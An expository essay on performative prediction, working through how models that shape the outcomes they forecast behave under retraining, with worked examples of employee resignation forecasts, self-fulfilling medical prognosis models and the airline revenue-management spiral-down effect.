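Hardt's remedy for strong feedback is regularization, a penalty on large forecasts. Norwell minimizes squared error plus δ times the square of the forecast. Engineers normally add such penalties to stop a model from fitting accidental patterns in its training data, but here the penalty weakens the feedback loop. The retrained forecast is the observed resignation rate divided by 1 + δ, so each round multiplies the distance to the fixed point by β/(1 + δ) instead of β. For positive feedback, retraining converges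 if δ is greater than β − 1.

With β = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, Norwell's forecasts rise from 10 percent to 14.7, 18.4 and 21.4, and eventually settle at 10/(1.5 − 1.2), or 33.3 percent. At that forecast, the resignation rate is 10 + 1.2 × 33.3, or 50 percent, so the forecast is too low by almost 17 points every year.

Norwell knows δ, so it could multiply the forecast by 1.5 and get the right figure. But it would have to hide that figure from managers, because if they saw a forecast of 50 percent, 70 percent would resign.

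A heavier penalty can help the staff in this example. If δ is 2.4, the forecast settles at 4.5 percent and 15.5 percent of staff resign, instead of 50 percent, because managers see lower scores and drive fewer people away. However, the forecast is too low by a larger factor. If the forecasts prompted helpful offers instead, employees would get less help under the same penalty.

Forecasts made with the penalty still preserve the relative sizes of different people's baselines. Suppose that 5 percent of warehouse staff and 10 percent of drivers would resign regardless of any forecast. With β = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the forecasts settle at 16.7 and 33.3 percent, and the actual rates are 25 and 50 percent. All four figures overstate the baselines, but drivers still have twice the risk of warehouse staff. That may be enough for a firm that uses its scores only to decide whom to talk to first. For such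 uses, Hardt also suggests replacing the penalty by rescaling all the forecasts to a fixed overall size after each retraining. The ranking then converges however strong the positive feedback is.

This works only if the feedback is equally strong for everyone. Hardt allows β to vary from person to person and finds that the stable forecasts then need not line up with the signal. Suppose office staff have a baseline of 12 percent and their managers ignore the scores, while drivers have a baseline of 10 percent and a β of 0.5. Without a penalty, the forecasts settle at 12 percent for office staff and 20 percent for drivers. With a penalty of 0.5, they settle at 8 and 10 percent. In both cases, the drivers rank above the office staff, who were more likely to leave in the first place. Since managers differ in how they use a score, a varying β seems more realistic than a uniform one.

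Convergence can also be slow. Hardt writes that if a click depends 90 percent on a platform's display ranking and 10 percent on the item's quality, repeated optimization will eventually settle on quality. In that case, each round removes about a tenth of the remaining distortion, so reducing it to a hundredth of its original size takes about 44 rounds. That would take less than a year with weekly retraining and about 44 years with annual retraining.

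### Reading the feedback from two retrainings

An organization that follows Hardt's model can calculate the stable forecast from three consecutive forecasts, which take two retrainings, instead of waiting for convergence. When β was 0.5, Norwell's forecasts were 10, 15 and 17.5 percent. The first change was 5 points and the second was 2.5, and dividing the second by the first gives β. Subtracting β times the first forecast from the second forecast gives the baseline, 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10 percent. The stable forecast is therefore 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 percent, which Norwell can deploy at once.

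If there is a penalty, Norwell multiplies the ratio by 1 + δ. The method works even when each retraining changes the forecast by more than the last. Forecasts of 10, 22 and 36.4 percent change by 12 and then 14.4 points, which gives β = 1.2 and again a baseline of 10 percent. The calculated stable forecast is then −50 percent, which is unusable, but the firm has learned that its scores are driving people out.

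These calculations treat the resignation rates as exact. With 2,000 employees, chance alone would move each year's rate by close to a percentage point, and the method divides one small difference by another, which magnifies these errors. For a true β of 0.5, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.23. Norwell could easily get any answer from 0, which would mean the forecasts have no effect, to 1, which would mean retraining never settles.

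Changes outside the firm can mislead it further. Suppose β is still 0.5 but a rival opens a depot before the third forecast, raising the baseline from 10 to 12 percent. The forecasts are now 10, 15 and 19.5 percent, and the ratio of the changes is 0.9. Norwell would conclude that its baseline was 6 percent and its stable forecast was 60 percent, but the correct stable forecast is 24 percent. Hardt acknowledges that when the signal or the feedback varies over time, the ratio no longer isolates β unless we know something about how they vary.

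*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) analyzes retraining when a share α of the data comes from a source that the model doesn't affect and that may change over time, while the rest responds to the model. As that source changes, the stable model moves and the retrained model lags behind it. If Norwell's baseline rose by one point a year with β = 0.5, the stable forecast would rise by two points a year, and the retrained forecast would eventually trail it by four points. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss from this lag depends on how far the stable model moves. Retraining on the latest data therefore works well when conditions drift slowly and badly when they change unpredictably.

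An outside source that stays constant makes retraining more likely to converge, because the ratio εβ/γ in the original theorem is multiplied by 1 − α. Norwell could create such a source by hiding the scores of a random half of its staff from their managers, as it might do anyway to measure the scores' effect. In the hidden half, 10 percent resign whatever the forecast is. With β = 1.2, resignations across the whole firm are then 10 percent plus 0.6 times the forecast, so retraining settles at 25 percent instead of continuing to rise. That forecast matches the firm's average but is wrong for both halves, since 10 percent resign in the hidden half and 40 percent in the half whose managers see the scores. Norwell would do better to train on the hidden half alone, which shows the 10 percent baseline directly.

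### When no single model is easy to find

Once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding a stable model is hard for any method, not just retraining. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Both problems are complete for the class PPAD, in which a solution always exists but nobody knows an efficient way to find one. How far above 1 the ratio must be for this result to hold depends on the precision required, and if the answer must be nearly exact, the problem is hard even when the ratio is barely above 1.

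The problem remains hard even when the loss is squared error and the response changes linearly with the model. The difficulty comes from having many parameters that affect one another and must each stay within a fixed range. Norwell's example is easy to solve because it has only one forecast.

Despite PPAD-hardness, someone could still find a fast algorithm for the whole class. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a limit that would hold even then. In the worst case, if a method learns about the response only by retraining on the data from one model after another, the number of retrainings it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

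They warn against adding a regularization penalty to escape the problem. The penalty increases the curvature γ and so lowers the ratio, but it can also eliminate the stable models worth finding. For example, a penalty of only δ = 0.03 removes two of the newspaper's three correct forecasts of a bank run, those at 60 and 90 percent, and leaves a single fixed point near 9.5 percent. Depositors would benefit, but the penalty removes those forecasts only because they are large, and it would also remove large forecasts of the bank's survival.

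Farina and Perdomo avoid the hardness results by letting an organization pick a model at random from several instead of always using the same one. They call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. Such mixtures always exist, and ordinary algorithms find them.

Online algorithms update a model after each new batch of data. An online algorithm has "no regret" if its average loss approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight, whatever data arrive. Farina and Perdomo prove that if an organization runs any no-regret algorithm and then picks at random among all the models it deployed, the resulting mixture is stable up to an error equal to the average regret. They assume nothing about how people respond, so the result also covers thresholds and strong feedback.

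In the example where forecasts alternated between 1 and 0, a small change to retraining makes them settle. If the organization retrains on all its data so far, instead of only the latest batch, each forecast is the average of the past outcomes. After a first forecast of 1, the next forecasts are 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, and they approach ½, which is also the optimal forecast.

With the same change, Norwell's forecasts for the hundred employees start from the 30 percent in its old records and run 30, 22.5, 25, 22.5, 24 and 25 percent, then stay close to the 25 percent threshold. They reach it every third year. In those years managers make offers and 15 percent of the employees resign. In the other years 30 percent do. The average is 25 percent, so no fixed forecast would have fitted the record noticeably better, and the mixture is stable. Yet the offer halves resignations, and Norwell makes it only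 one year in three. Stability concerns only the forecasting error, so it doesn't show whether the firm should make the offer every year.

The number of deployments required is a practical obstacle. For a loss that is convex but not strongly convex, Farina and Perdomo's guarantee improves with the square root of the number of models deployed, so cutting the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many deployments. Their later paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), argues that deployments are often scarcer than data. A large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but put a new model into production only a few dozen times a year.

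Their new algorithm repeatedly narrows the set of possible models, and the number of deployments it needs grows in proportion to d × log(1/error), where d is the number of parameters. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when the required error is small. For ten parameters and an error of 0.01, the formula gives about 46 deployments, though it leaves out constant and logarithmic factors that could raise the number. The platform might make that many deployments in a year or two, but Norwell, which retrains every January, would need about 46 years. Neither could make enough deployments for a neural network with millions of parameters.

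If εβ/γ is at most 1, the organization can average the parameters of the models in the mixture to get a single stable model. Otherwise it may have to keep choosing among the models at random, and two employees with identical records could get different scores from different models, which an employer might find hard to defend.

### Organizations remember

The convergence theorem and most results that build on it assume that the same model always produces the same data. Perdomo and colleagues state this as a requirement, and Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that it means the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed.

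People in organizations also react to past scores and decisions. Employees who received no offer last year remember it when the scores change, and managers remember the old scores. A score of 20 percent can therefore have a different effect in the fifth year of a program than in the first.

In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the new data depend on both the deployed model and the previous round's data. They prove that retraining still converges if both influences are weak enough, but the limit is stricter than when the data depend only on the model. With squared error, a sensitivity below 1 is enough in that simpler case. When the data respond equally to the model and to the previous round's data, they give an example in which retraining fails for any sensitivity above ½.

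Norwell can show why. Suppose that people also resign because their colleagues did, and that

resignation rate = 4% + 0.6 × forecast + 0.6 × last year's rate.

Before the firm had a model, the resignation rate held steady at 10 percent, since 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10. If the forecast had the same 0.6 effect but colleagues' departures had none, retraining would settle at 25 percent with a baseline of 10 percent. When both have an effect, each percentage point in last year's rate adds 1.2 points to this year's, because retraining sets the forecast equal to last year's rate. Resignations run 10, 16, 23.2, 31.8 and 42.2 percent in successive years, and keep rising.

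Applying Hardt's two-step method to the changes of 6 and 7.2 points gives β = 1.2 and a baseline of 4 percent, so Norwell would conclude that only 4 percent of its staff would leave if it stopped making forecasts. The true figure is 10 percent. The method's estimate is too low because it counts the effect of people following their colleagues out as an effect of the forecast.

Brown and colleagues also study delayed retraining, in which the organization keeps one model in use until the response has settled before fitting the next. Delay wouldn't make Norwell's retraining settle here, because it gives colleagues' departures time to prompt more departures. If Norwell held the forecast at 10 percent, resignations would climb to 25 percent, and if it then held the forecast at 25 percent, they would climb to 47.5 percent.

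Waiting to retrain is more useful when people respond slowly without amplifying the change. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, several groups learn about a new model at different speeds, so some are still reacting to an old one. At Norwell, head office might hear about a change in the scores at once and the depots a year or two later. An organization that waits for every group to catch up reaches a stable model in about the same time as one that retrains every round, and it retrains less often.

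Memory can even stabilize a loop that would otherwise alternate. Suppose offers are so effective that β is −1.2. Without memory, a forecast of 10 percent prevents every resignation, the next forecast is zero, nobody gets an offer, and 10 percent leave again. Now suppose resignations move only halfway each year from last year's rate toward the level the current forecast would eventually produce. Brown and colleagues call this kind of gradual adjustment geometric decay. Resignations then run 10, 5 and 4.5 percent and stay close to 4.5, because the slower response limits the overcorrection.

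Whether an organization's memory helps or harms therefore depends on what people remember and how they react to it, which the forecasts and outcomes alone may not show. Farina and Perdomo's result for online algorithms holds however the data depend on the models deployed so far. But it guarantees only that the algorithm does about as well on the data that arrived as the best fixed model would have done on the same data. If Norwell's resignations spiral upward for ten years, the guarantee compares its forecasts with other forecasts of those ten years, not with a decade in which managers never saw a score and resignations stayed at 10 percent.

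## Why an accurate forecast can still do harm

Norwell's stable forecast of 20 percent was accurate, but it caused half of the resignations it predicted. A firm that checks only whether a forecast is accurate and stable can't tell whether using it leaves people better off.

Hospitals face the same problem with more at stake. Doctors use prediction models to decide who gets a treatment, and hospitals often adopt a model because it predicted well in tests on patient records. Such a model can harm patients while its measured accuracy holds steady or improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows when this happens.

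### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

In one example, a medical center gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so experts advise the center to treat fewer people. It decides to treat only those likely to live longest, assuming the side effects are worth it for them. Its researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor was growing before treatment. Patients with fast-growing tumors tend to die sooner, so the model predicts lower survival for them, and the center stops treating them. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the center is withholding it from the patients it would have helped.

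Suppose the center has 100 patients with slow tumors and 100 with fast tumors. Of those with slow tumors, 60 live six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast tumors, 40 live six months with it and 20 without it.

| Policy | Slow tumors: alive at six months | Fast tumors: alive at six months | Overall survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 50% | 0.60 |
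| Treat only slow tumors | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 40% | 0.71 |

Under the new policy, twenty more people die within six months, yet the model appears to have improved because its AUC rises. When a model gives only two different scores, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher score and the share of the dead who had the lower one. Under the old policy, both shares are 60 in 100, so the AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy, 60 of the 80 survivors (75 percent) had slow tumors and 80 of the 120 dead (67 percent) had fast ones, so the AUC is 0.71.

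The model ranks the patients exactly as it did before. Its AUC rises because the center has widened the survival gap between the two groups from 20 points to 40.

The harm would be the same even if radiotherapy worked against slow tumors. Patients with slow tumors receive it under both policies, so if it raised their survival from 40 to 60 percent, every figure in the table would stay the same. A hospital can therefore cause this harm with a treatment that works equally well for everyone.

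Some doctors ration treatment by prognosis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

### When harm and a higher AUC go together

Van Amsterdam and colleagues define a model, together with its treatment threshold, as self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. The usual definition instead requires that the predicted outcome became more likely. Both definitions fit the patients with fast-growing tumors, whose risk of dying within six months rose from 60 to 80 percent. They call a model harmful if some group of patients does worse than under the old policy.

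In a deliberately simple example, a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one now treats only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. The prediction depends on a single yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumor is growing fast, which splits patients into two groups. The mix of patients stays the same. If the new policy treats one group and not the other, exactly one group's treatment has changed. Deploying the model is harmful if that group has lost a treatment that helped it or gained one that hurts it.

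The AUC rises when the gap between the groups widens. Since only one group's outcomes can change, either the patients with the better prognosis are doing better or those with the worse prognosis are doing worse. Anyone who knows the old policy can tell which group's outcomes changed, and so whether the model helped or harmed.

| Whom the model selects for treatment | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
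|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to have a good outcome, such as survival | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome, such as survival | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to have a bad outcome, such as a heart attack | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to have a bad outcome, such as a heart attack | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

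The radiotherapy center belongs in the first row. In that row, harm and a higher AUC always occur together if the treatment helps everyone, because the hospital takes it away from patients who were already doing worse. In the last row, they occur together only if the treatment hurts high-risk patients. That is less common, since regulators usually want a trial showing that a treatment helps on average, but a treatment that passes can still hurt some group.

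None of these conditions involves the model's accuracy before deployment, so a model with an AUC of 0.95 on old records can do this kind of harm as easily as one with an AUC of 0.60.

To test whether the harm requires extreme conditions, van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated the results for a large grid of invented patient populations. According to the paper's 2023 preprint, they varied how common the feature was, how strongly it predicted the outcome, how much the treatment helped or hurt, and how much its effect differed between the groups. Before accounting for that difference between groups, the treatment multiplied the odds of the outcome by at most 2.5, enough to raise a 38 percent chance to 60 percent. The settings allow 4,840 combinations, but the researchers dropped those in which the feature did not predict the outcome.

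In the grid, some models did harm even though the treatment helped on average and the model's AUC had risen, in some cases by more than 0.1. This didn't require large differences between groups in the treatment's effect, or other unusual numbers. The grid can't show how often such harm occurs, because its combinations of values don't come from real hospitals.

They offer the table for hospitals that have already deployed a model without a randomized trial and want to know whether it did harm. They don't recommend it for approving new models, for which they would prefer a trial.

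### What calibration can and can't reveal

Checking the model's calibration would have revealed the harm to patients with fast-growing tumors, which the AUC did not show. The model learned from records from when the center treated everyone, so it predicts that 40 percent of these patients will live six months. Once the center stops treating them, only 20 percent live that long.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general result about this. For each group of patients,

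change in outcome rate = change in treatment × effect of treatment,

where the change in treatment is 1 if the group gains the treatment, −1 if it loses it, and 0 otherwise. For fast tumors, that gives −1 × 20, a fall of 20 percentage points. A model that was calibrated on the old data remains calibrated only if the product is zero for every group. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for people on whom the treatment had no effect. They conclude that a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for deciding whom to treat.

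That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the theorem covers only the predicted outcome. If the center had stopped treating slow tumors instead, survival would have stayed at 60 and 40 percent, and neither the calibration nor the AUC would have changed. But a hundred patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that didn't improve their survival, which is what the experts wanted. The theorem is also not a reason to reject models that hospitals use for other purposes, such as estimating how many beds they will need.

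Retraining can remove the warning that a calibration check gives. If the center refits its model on the new data, the model gives patients with slow tumors a 60 percent chance of survival and those with fast tumors 20 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent, the center treats the same patients as before and gets the same results. The model is now calibrated and performatively stable, and its AUC is still 0.71. The theorem correctly implies that the second deployment changed nothing, but this compares it only with the first deployment. The current data include no treated patients with fast tumors, so nobody can tell from them that twice as many of these patients used to survive.

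### A helpful model that looks worse

A model can also fail these checks because it worked, as Norwell's did when its offers kept people from resigning. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the pressure never drops. Anyone who then compares the warnings with what happened will think the model overestimates the risk.

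Suppose the model gives 100 patients a 40 percent risk of low blood pressure and another 100 a 10 percent risk, and both figures are right if nobody acts on them. Early treatment cuts the first group's risk to 15 percent. The ward has 25 fewer cases, but the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.56, and its high-risk forecasts are now 25 percentage points too high. If the hospital dropped the model for poor performance, the ward would have those 25 cases again.

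Balcarcel and colleagues argue that the models that prompt the most successful treatment may look the least accurate. They suggest recording how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If clinicians usually follow them and the model seems to overestimate risk, the treatment may be working. This isn't proof, because the record would look the same if the model had always overestimated risk and the treatment didn't work.

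The sepsis model is hypothetical. Van Amsterdam and colleagues raise the possibility that successful treatment may also explain why a widely used commercial sepsis model did poorly in a 2021 evaluation, but they don't show that it does. They also note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI deals mostly with predictive performance. A hospital that monitored only predictive performance could keep the radiotherapy model and drop the sepsis model.

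### Beyond two groups and a fixed policy

Van Amsterdam and colleagues acknowledge that their simple setting limits how far the results apply to real hospitals. Few hospitals have treated everyone or no one, and most models use more than one yes-or-no feature.

The figures in their table depend most on the old policy. Suppose radiotherapy raises six-month survival by 20 percentage points for both kinds of tumor, but the center has room to treat only half of its patients and has been choosing them by lottery. Then 50 of the 100 patients with slow tumors live six months, and 30 of the 100 with fast tumors. If the center now gives every place to patients with slow tumors, the figures become 60 and 20. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, as it did before, but overall survival stays at 40 percent because ten more patients with slow tumors survive and ten more with fast tumors die.

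No row of the table fits this case, because both groups' treatment has changed. In the simple setting, a model that harms one group also lowers the average outcome, since nobody else's outcome changes. Here, patients with fast tumors do worse but the average stays the same. If radiotherapy worked better on slow tumors than on fast ones, the average would rise, and the center would have to decide whether that justified the harm to patients with fast tumors.

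The calibration check can also miss harm when patients differ in ways the model doesn't distinguish. Suppose radiotherapy helps younger patients with fast tumors and hurts an equal number of older ones by the same amount. Withdrawing it would leave the group's survival at 40 percent and the model still perfectly calibrated, even though the younger patients had lost a treatment that worked. Van Amsterdam and colleagues rule this out in their proof by assuming that treatment has the same average effect on all patients with the same score. They leave for future work the question of harm to groups that the model doesn't distinguish.

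They also assume that doctors always follow the threshold. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) distinguishes between the use of a model, the clinician's decision, and the treatment the patient receives, because the decision may differ from the model's recommendation and the treatment may differ from the decision. If doctors at the radiotherapy center ignored the model for half of the patients with fast tumors, 30 of the 100 would survive instead of 20. A treatment that matches the recommendation doesn't show that the model influenced the doctor, who might have chosen it anyway.

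### Forecasts of death in intensive care

In intensive care, doctors sometimes withhold or withdraw life support because they expect a patient to die or to be left severely disabled. Balcarcel and colleagues give an example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Because ECMO is scarce and risky, a hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. Its model predicts a 9 percent chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. This patient and others like them don't get ECMO, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on these deaths, its forecast for such patients drops to zero. Better machines might since have made ECMO worthwhile for them, but the hospital's records would never show it.

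The ECMO case is a clinical argument with illustrative figures. So is the warning by Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, that AI could make self-fulfilling prophecies worse by learning from the deaths that followed its own predictions. They also point out that any cutoff for calling treatment futile is arbitrary, and that a patient who would otherwise certainly die may reasonably want treatment with a very small chance of success.

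The data on the underlying problem concern simple scores, medical tests and doctors' judgment rather than machine-learning models. *Full medical support for intracerebral hemorrhage* (Morgenstern, Zahuranec and colleagues, 2015) followed 109 patients with bleeding in the brain at five American hospitals. All had reduced consciousness, and their doctors planned to give full treatment for at least five days, without early do-not-resuscitate orders. A standard score based on age, level of consciousness and the size and location of the bleeding predicted that 50 percent would die within 30 days, but only 20.2 percent did. Patients with higher scores still died more often, but the score overstated the risk at every level.

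The gap of 30 points is too large to be due to chance, but early treatment limits may not explain all of it. The score was more than ten years old, and intensive care had improved since. The hospitals also left out 148 patients with early do-not-resuscitate orders, who were older and less conscious on arrival than those included. Comparing each patient's outcome with the prediction for their score corrects for part of that difference, but not for factors the score omits.

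Some survivors recovered poorly. Three months after the bleeding, 27 percent of the patients had died, 21.5 percent were bedridden and needed constant care, and 30 percent could at least walk without another person's help. Whether full treatment left a patient better off depended partly on which of these outcomes they would have accepted.

A do-not-resuscitate order is supposed to rule out only attempts to restart the heart or breathing. But *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose* reports that brain-hemorrhage patients with early orders also received less active care overall. When hospitals introduced a new package of care, the share of patients with early orders fell from 27.5 to 16.1 percent, and the researchers found no evidence of harm from futile resuscitation attempts. A pessimistic forecast may therefore affect a patient's treatment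 beyond the decision it was meant to inform.

It is hardest to find out what would have happened to patients who died after doctors withdrew treatment. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked experts to estimate this. Of 2,391 patients comatose after cardiac arrest at one American center, 620 regained consciousness and left the hospital alive. Another 1,431 died either after doctors withdrew life support or from organ failure or a second arrest, in which case doctors may have held back some treatments. Small groups drawn from 38 specialists reviewed each death and judged the patient's chance of waking and leaving the hospital if full treatment had continued.

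In 913 of the 1,431 cases, at least one expert put the patient's chance of recovery at 1 percent or more. All the reviewers put it at 1 percent or more in only 227 cases, and at 10 percent or more in only 18. The study therefore gives no reason to think that most of these patients would have recovered, but it does show that the recorded deaths are weak evidence of who could have. Counting every uncertain case as a recovery would raise the center's rate of good outcomes from 26 percent to 86 percent.

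The experts' estimates may themselves be biased, because they knew that the patients had died and had trained in hospitals where a poor prognosis often leads doctors to withdraw treatment. A study of traumatic brain injury relied less on opinion. It compared patients whose treatment was withdrawn with similar patients whose treatment continued. According to *Neurological Outcome Beyond the ICU in Patients with Severe Acute Brain Injury*, the results suggested that a substantial proportion of those who died might have survived and become partly independent within a year. The comparison depends on how well the patients were matched, and doctors may have seen signs in them that the records don't contain.

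The direct way to test a poor prognosis is to continue treatment and see who recovers. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) explains that doctors hesitate to do this because, if the prognosis is right, the patient may survive in the condition that the patient and family wanted to avoid. Withdrawing treatment can therefore be a reasonable decision, even though it prevents anyone from learning whether the forecast was right. The paper also cites a review in which only 9 of 73 studies of coma prognosis reported even withholding test results from the doctors making these decisions.

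The best evidence that some poor prognoses are right comes from patients whose treatment continued. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 101 German patients who were still comatose three days after cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had recovered well enough to walk unaided, and 68 had died or were more severely disabled.

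Some patients who recovered had had a bad result on a single test in the first week. Among those who had each test, 5 of 29 had lacked the eye reflexes doctors check, and 2 of 19 had shown a highly abnormal pattern of brain activity. But none of the 16 patients who had at least two bad results when doctors assessed them over two weeks recovered well. The same was true for pairs of recommended tests in larger groups of patients in South Korea and Italy, where doctors rarely or never withdrew treatment.

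These findings are evidence against the idea that self-fulfilling prophecies explain all the apparent accuracy of coma prognosis. But so few patients recovered in the German study that some pairs of tests could still be wrong for up to 17 percent of the patients who would recover. Fewer than a quarter of the patients who did badly had at least two bad test results, which leaves doctors uncertain about most of the others.

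Goetze and colleagues also compared their patients with 39 others whom they had excluded because doctors withdrew treatment early. The excluded patients' test results resembled those of people who did badly despite continued care, and were often worse. That suggests few of the excluded patients would have recovered with continued treatment, though their doctors had seen the same test results when they decided to withdraw it.

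Timing affects the risk of a mistake. When Goetze and colleagues used each patient's first reflex test instead of the last one within two weeks, the share of recovering patients with a bad result rose from 3 to 18 percent. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* notes that the Neurocritical Care Society advises waiting at least 72 hours before deciding to withdraw treatment after a severe brain injury. At the center that Elmer and colleagues studied, half of the withdrawals for a poor neurological prognosis came within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest, and a quarter within 37.

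## When one model's decisions become another model's data

Once doctors withdraw life support from a coma patient, the hospital's records can't show whether the patient would have recovered. Everyday decisions hide outcomes too. An airline that sells someone a cheap ticket doesn't find out whether they would have paid full fare, and police officers don't discover crimes on streets they don't visit. In both cases, the records can become less accurate even if people's preferences and behavior stay the same. Any model trained on those records inherits the error, even if the team training it has never heard of the earlier model that caused it.

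### The spiral-down effect

Airlines sell identical seats on a flight at different fares and hold some back for passengers who will pay more. The number held back is called the protection level. When only that many seats are left, the airline stops selling cheap tickets.

Littlewood's rule, published in 1972, determines how many seats an airline should hold back for full-fare passengers. The airline should hold back one more seat as long as the chance of selling it at full fare, multiplied by the full fare, exceeds the cheap fare. If the fares are 400 and 100, the chance has to be more than one in four. An airline working from past sales therefore holds back the number of seats that full-fare sales did not exceed on 75 percent of flights.

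*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) studies what happens when an airline keeps applying such a rule to passengers who would pay full fare but take a cheap ticket if they can get one. *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009) works through an example modeled on that paper's. A plane has 60 seats, and 50 people want to take each flight. All of them would pay 400 but prefer to pay 100. The airline starts at the best possible level, with all 60 seats reserved for full fare, so it sells 50 full-fare tickets and takes in 20,000.

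Its records now contain one flight with 50 full-fare sales, so it holds back 50 seats next time. That puts ten cheap tickets on sale, ten passengers who would have paid full fare buy them, and full-fare sales drop to 40. After two more flights like this, three of the four flights on record had 40 full-fare sales. Under the rule, it then holds back 40 seats, which puts 20 cheap tickets on sale.

| Flights | Seats held back | Full-fare sales | Cheap sales | Revenue per flight |
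|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257–1,024 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1,025 onward | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

By the 257th flight, in the ninth month of a daily route, revenue has fallen by 75 percent. The same 50 people would still pay 400, but the airline ends up holding back no seats for full-fare passengers and selling no full-fare tickets, so its forecast of zero full-fare sales is exactly right. Protecting zero seats is the only fixed point in this example, and no other protection level earns less.

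Each stage lasts four times as long as the one before, because three-quarters of all the records must show the lower number before the rule uses it. An airline that used only data from its latest flight would reach the lowest revenue on the sixth flight. Training on the whole history only delays the decline here, although it stabilized the alternating forecasts described earlier.

### The mistake behind the spiral

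In an earlier version of the 2006 paper, with the same title, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) point out that in general there is no fixed number of people who want full-fare tickets, because what people buy depends on what is on sale. The airline assumes there is such a number and that it can learn it from sales. Its forecast of full-fare sales may be very accurate for the protection level it is using, but the airline wrongly assumes that the same forecast would hold at any other level.

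More complete data wouldn't fix this. Eijken's airline sees every customer who arrives, and its revenue still collapses. One flight with no cheap tickets would reveal 50 people willing to pay 400, but the rule would count it as a single record among hundreds.

Littlewood's rule is right under the conditions it was meant for: every passenger wants only one kind of ticket, the people who want cheap tickets all book first, and the airline counts everyone who asks for a full-fare ticket, even after the plane is full. The count then doesn't depend on how many seats the airline held back.

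Kleywegt and colleagues simulated an airline that gets these conditions partly wrong. It has 100 seats, and the cheap fare is 70 percent of the full one. On average, 50 people who want only cheap tickets book first, then 50 who would take either, and then 50 who want only full-fare tickets. The airline believes that there are 75 people in the first group, none in the second, and 75 in the third. The best protection level, meaning the number of seats reserved for full-fare customers, is 95. If the airline never updated its mistaken beliefs, it would choose 70.

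If the airline instead adjusts the level after each flight based on its full-fare sales, the level falls from 100 to the worst possible value. Measured in full fares, revenue per flight is about 97 at the best level, 91 if the original mistake is left uncorrected, and 70 at the level the airline learns from its data. Learning from the data therefore loses the airline several times as much revenue as the original mistake.

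These planes are full, unlike Eijken's. Cheap tickets fill all the seats that the airline doesn't hold back, so full-fare sales can hardly ever exceed the protection level. The airline therefore almost never sees sales that would justify raising that level.

### When the spiral stops

The direction of the spiral depends on how many people want to fly and which of them the airline counts. If 60 people wanted the 60 seats in Eijken's example, the number of seats held back for full-fare passengers would stay wherever it started. Holding back 30 seats, for instance, would produce 30 full-fare sales, which would seem to confirm the choice. If 70 people wanted to fly, holding back 30 seats would leave 40 people asking for full-fare tickets. An airline that counted all 40 would hold back more and more seats until it had no cheap tickets left to sell, while one that counted only the 30 full-fare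 tickets it sold would keep holding back 30.

The fares also affect how many seats an airline holds back over time. Eijken recounts a result for an airline that fits a bell curve to past sales, when those sales on average equal the number of seats held back. That number falls over time if the cheap fare is more than half the full fare, because Littlewood's rule then picks a number below the average of past sales, and the next sales are lower as well. It rises if the cheap fare is less than half. If the airline fits an exponential curve instead, the dividing line is about 37 percent of the full fare.

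An airline can also try to model the flexible passengers directly. Eijken simulated a version of the standard method that accounts for people who buy a more expensive ticket once the cheap ones are gone. This reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. He adds that stopping the spiral shouldn't be the main aim, since some methods that prevent it still earn little. An airline that always held back ten seats would have no spiral and would earn 5,000 a flight.

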